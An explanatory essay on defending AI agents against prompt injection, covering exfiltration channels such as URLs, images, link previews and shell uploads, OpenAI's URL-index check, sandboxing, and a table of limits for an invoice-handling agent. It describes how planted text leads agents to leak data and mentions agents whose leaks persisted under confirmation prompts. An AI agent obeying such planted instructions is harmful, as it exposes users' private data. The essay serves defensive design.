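EchoLeak showed that private data can leak as part of a web address that software opens automatically. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that covers only this channel. It compares the exact address with an index of public pages, built by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. An address in the index existed independently of the user's data, so the agent may open it. Otherwise, the agent has to find another source, or the user gets a warning and decides whether to open it. A list of trusted sites isn't enough, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

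OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL of a link it opens, and the page may still be false or hostile. Embrace The Red notes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that an attacker could still extract a limited amount of data, and that OpenAI's URL check helps only in products whose developers have adopted it. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the check interrupts ordinary browsing. Other software can open links on the agent's behalf. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) describes chat programs that fetch a preview of any link posted in them, so an agent could leak data just by posting one.

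A safeguard in the tool that opens links gives a terminal agent partial protection at best, because a shell command can upload a file without using that tool. Controlling such uploads requires a limit on the network itself.

### Making harm smaller or reversible

The remaining measures don't depend on recognising attacks. They include sandboxes, credentials with narrow rights, draft-only email access and delayed deletion. All work equally well against attackers and honest mistakes, and they differ mainly in which harms they make reversible.

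Deletion is the easiest harm to undo if a copy exists where the agent can't reach it. A wrong edit is also reversible if the system keeps earlier versions, but somebody has to notice it first. A bank can sometimes recall a payment.

Backups can restore a file, but neither they nor delays protect confidentiality, because the sender cannot remove a disclosed price list from a competitor's memory or from copies the sender doesn't know about. Passwords and tokens are a partial exception because the owner can cancel them, though this doesn't undo what a thief did in the meantime. The control therefore has to act before the data leaves, by keeping the data out of the agent's reach or by blocking the channels through which it could leave.

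Letting an agent draft email but not send it protects only that channel. A draft addressed to the wrong person does no harm until someone sends it, as long as outsiders can't open the drafts folder. This protection depends on someone checking the draft, and permission prompts have the same weakness. People are more likely to read prompts that appear only before irreversible actions than prompts that appear before every command, but OpenAI's confirmation policy did not measurably reduce GPT-6 Astra's leaks.

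How much a limit reduces the work an agent completes depends on whether it restricts the agent's tools or its account permissions. In the tests by Bechard and colleagues, agents with a short list of narrow tools completed less than half as many business tasks as agents with a terminal. Giving an agent a general tool but an account with narrow permissions may reduce completed work less, since it blocks only what the account shouldn't do anyway. None of the trials described here measured that.

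### The measures applied to the invoices

Tight limits suit the bookkeeper's job because its steps are known in advance and none of them requires the agent to send, pay or delete anything. The table lists one reasonable choice for each part of the job.

| Part of the job | Measure to choose | Harm it prevents | Cost in work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | A login that can only read, for a mailbox that receives only invoices | Deleted mail; exposure of salary letters and other private messages | Someone has to redirect suppliers' mail | Planted text still reaches the model |
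| Matching orders | Read access to this year's orders; results go into a new file | Overwritten or deleted orders | The agent can't find an order filed elsewhere | A wrong match that looks right |
| Checking suppliers' websites | A separate session with no access to mail or orders, limited to addresses already on file | Data leaving in a web request | New suppliers need a manual check | A false page on a hijacked site |
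| Updating bank details | No access; the bookkeeper phones a number already on file | Payments to a fraudster | One call for each change | The number on file is itself wrong |
| Writing to suppliers | Drafts only, to addresses in the supplier register | Mail to strangers; replies nobody approved | Someone reads and sends every draft | One supplier's prices in a draft to another, if the reader misses them |
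| Running scripts | A sandbox with no network and a copy of the files | Theft by a replaced script; damage to the originals | Scripts that need the internet fail | Wrong results copied back by hand |

Most measures in the table rely on settings outside the model, so they would still work even if the model followed every planted instruction. They don't catch false information that arrives through a proper channel. The bookkeeper still depends on a careful model, a second source or a phone call to catch that.

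### Three positions on protection

Specialists disagree about which kind of measure deserves the most effort. Some favour training the model to be more robust and monitoring what it does. They argue that training is the only measure that applies to every task the agent takes on, including those nobody could plan or write rules for. It can also in principle reduce all three risks at once, because a model with better judgement makes fewer mistakes, leaks less and is harder to fool. Such a model can sometimes recognise a false approval that has the same form as a real one, which a fixed rule can't do. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would. Firms already trust fallible employees with email and orders, and rely on supervision to catch their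 mistakes.

The weak point is that one model serves millions of users, so a text that tricks it may work on every copy, whereas a trick that fools an employee fools one person. The PIPETTE study also suggests that developers can't easily tell from their own collection of attacks which tricks they have missed.

Others would constrain the system around the model. Willison argues that attackers look for whatever a probabilistic defence lets through, so adding more AI to watch the AI leaves the same kind of gap. A rule in ordinary software has no such gap within its scope. OpenAI makes a related point about customer service, where a company expects callers to deceive its staff sometimes and so uses software to cap the refunds staff can give. The cap also protects against honest mistakes. But such limits make agents less general. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*,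 a paper Willison (2025) recommends, acknowledges that its patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. People buy terminal agents largely because they can attempt arbitrary tasks, and users tend to switch off constraints that irritate them.

The third position is to withhold one of the three conditions for data theft: private data, untrusted text or a way to send data out. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) discusses a broader proposal, the "Agents Rule of Two", which covers changing data or settings as well as communicating with the outside. Withholding a condition doesn't require a policy language or an opinion about the model, and if the condition is absent, no attack can steal the data. But EchoLeak sent data out through an image, and chat programs fetch link previews, so a user may believe that a way out is closed when it isn't. Closing the way out also doesn't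 prevent deleted files or false bank details, which is why the Rule of Two includes changes. The measure can't be used for jobs that need all three conditions.

The choice of measure depends mostly on the job. Where the work allows it, the best first step is to withhold one of the conditions for a data leak, because secrecy is the one thing that nobody can restore afterwards. The bookkeeper's agent can work without a way to send data out. A programmer's agent that must browse the web and install packages can't, but the programmer can keep customer data and production logins off the machine. Limits on deletion and payment should come next, since they interfere little with jobs that rarely involve either.

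The remaining case is an assistant that answers strangers' email using private files. It needs all three conditions to be useful, and a fixed plan suits it badly because each reply depends on what the stranger wrote. It has to rely on the model's own resistance, a gate and a person who reads the drafts. If the owner lets it send replies unread, only the model's resistance and the gate remain, and neither is guaranteed to work.
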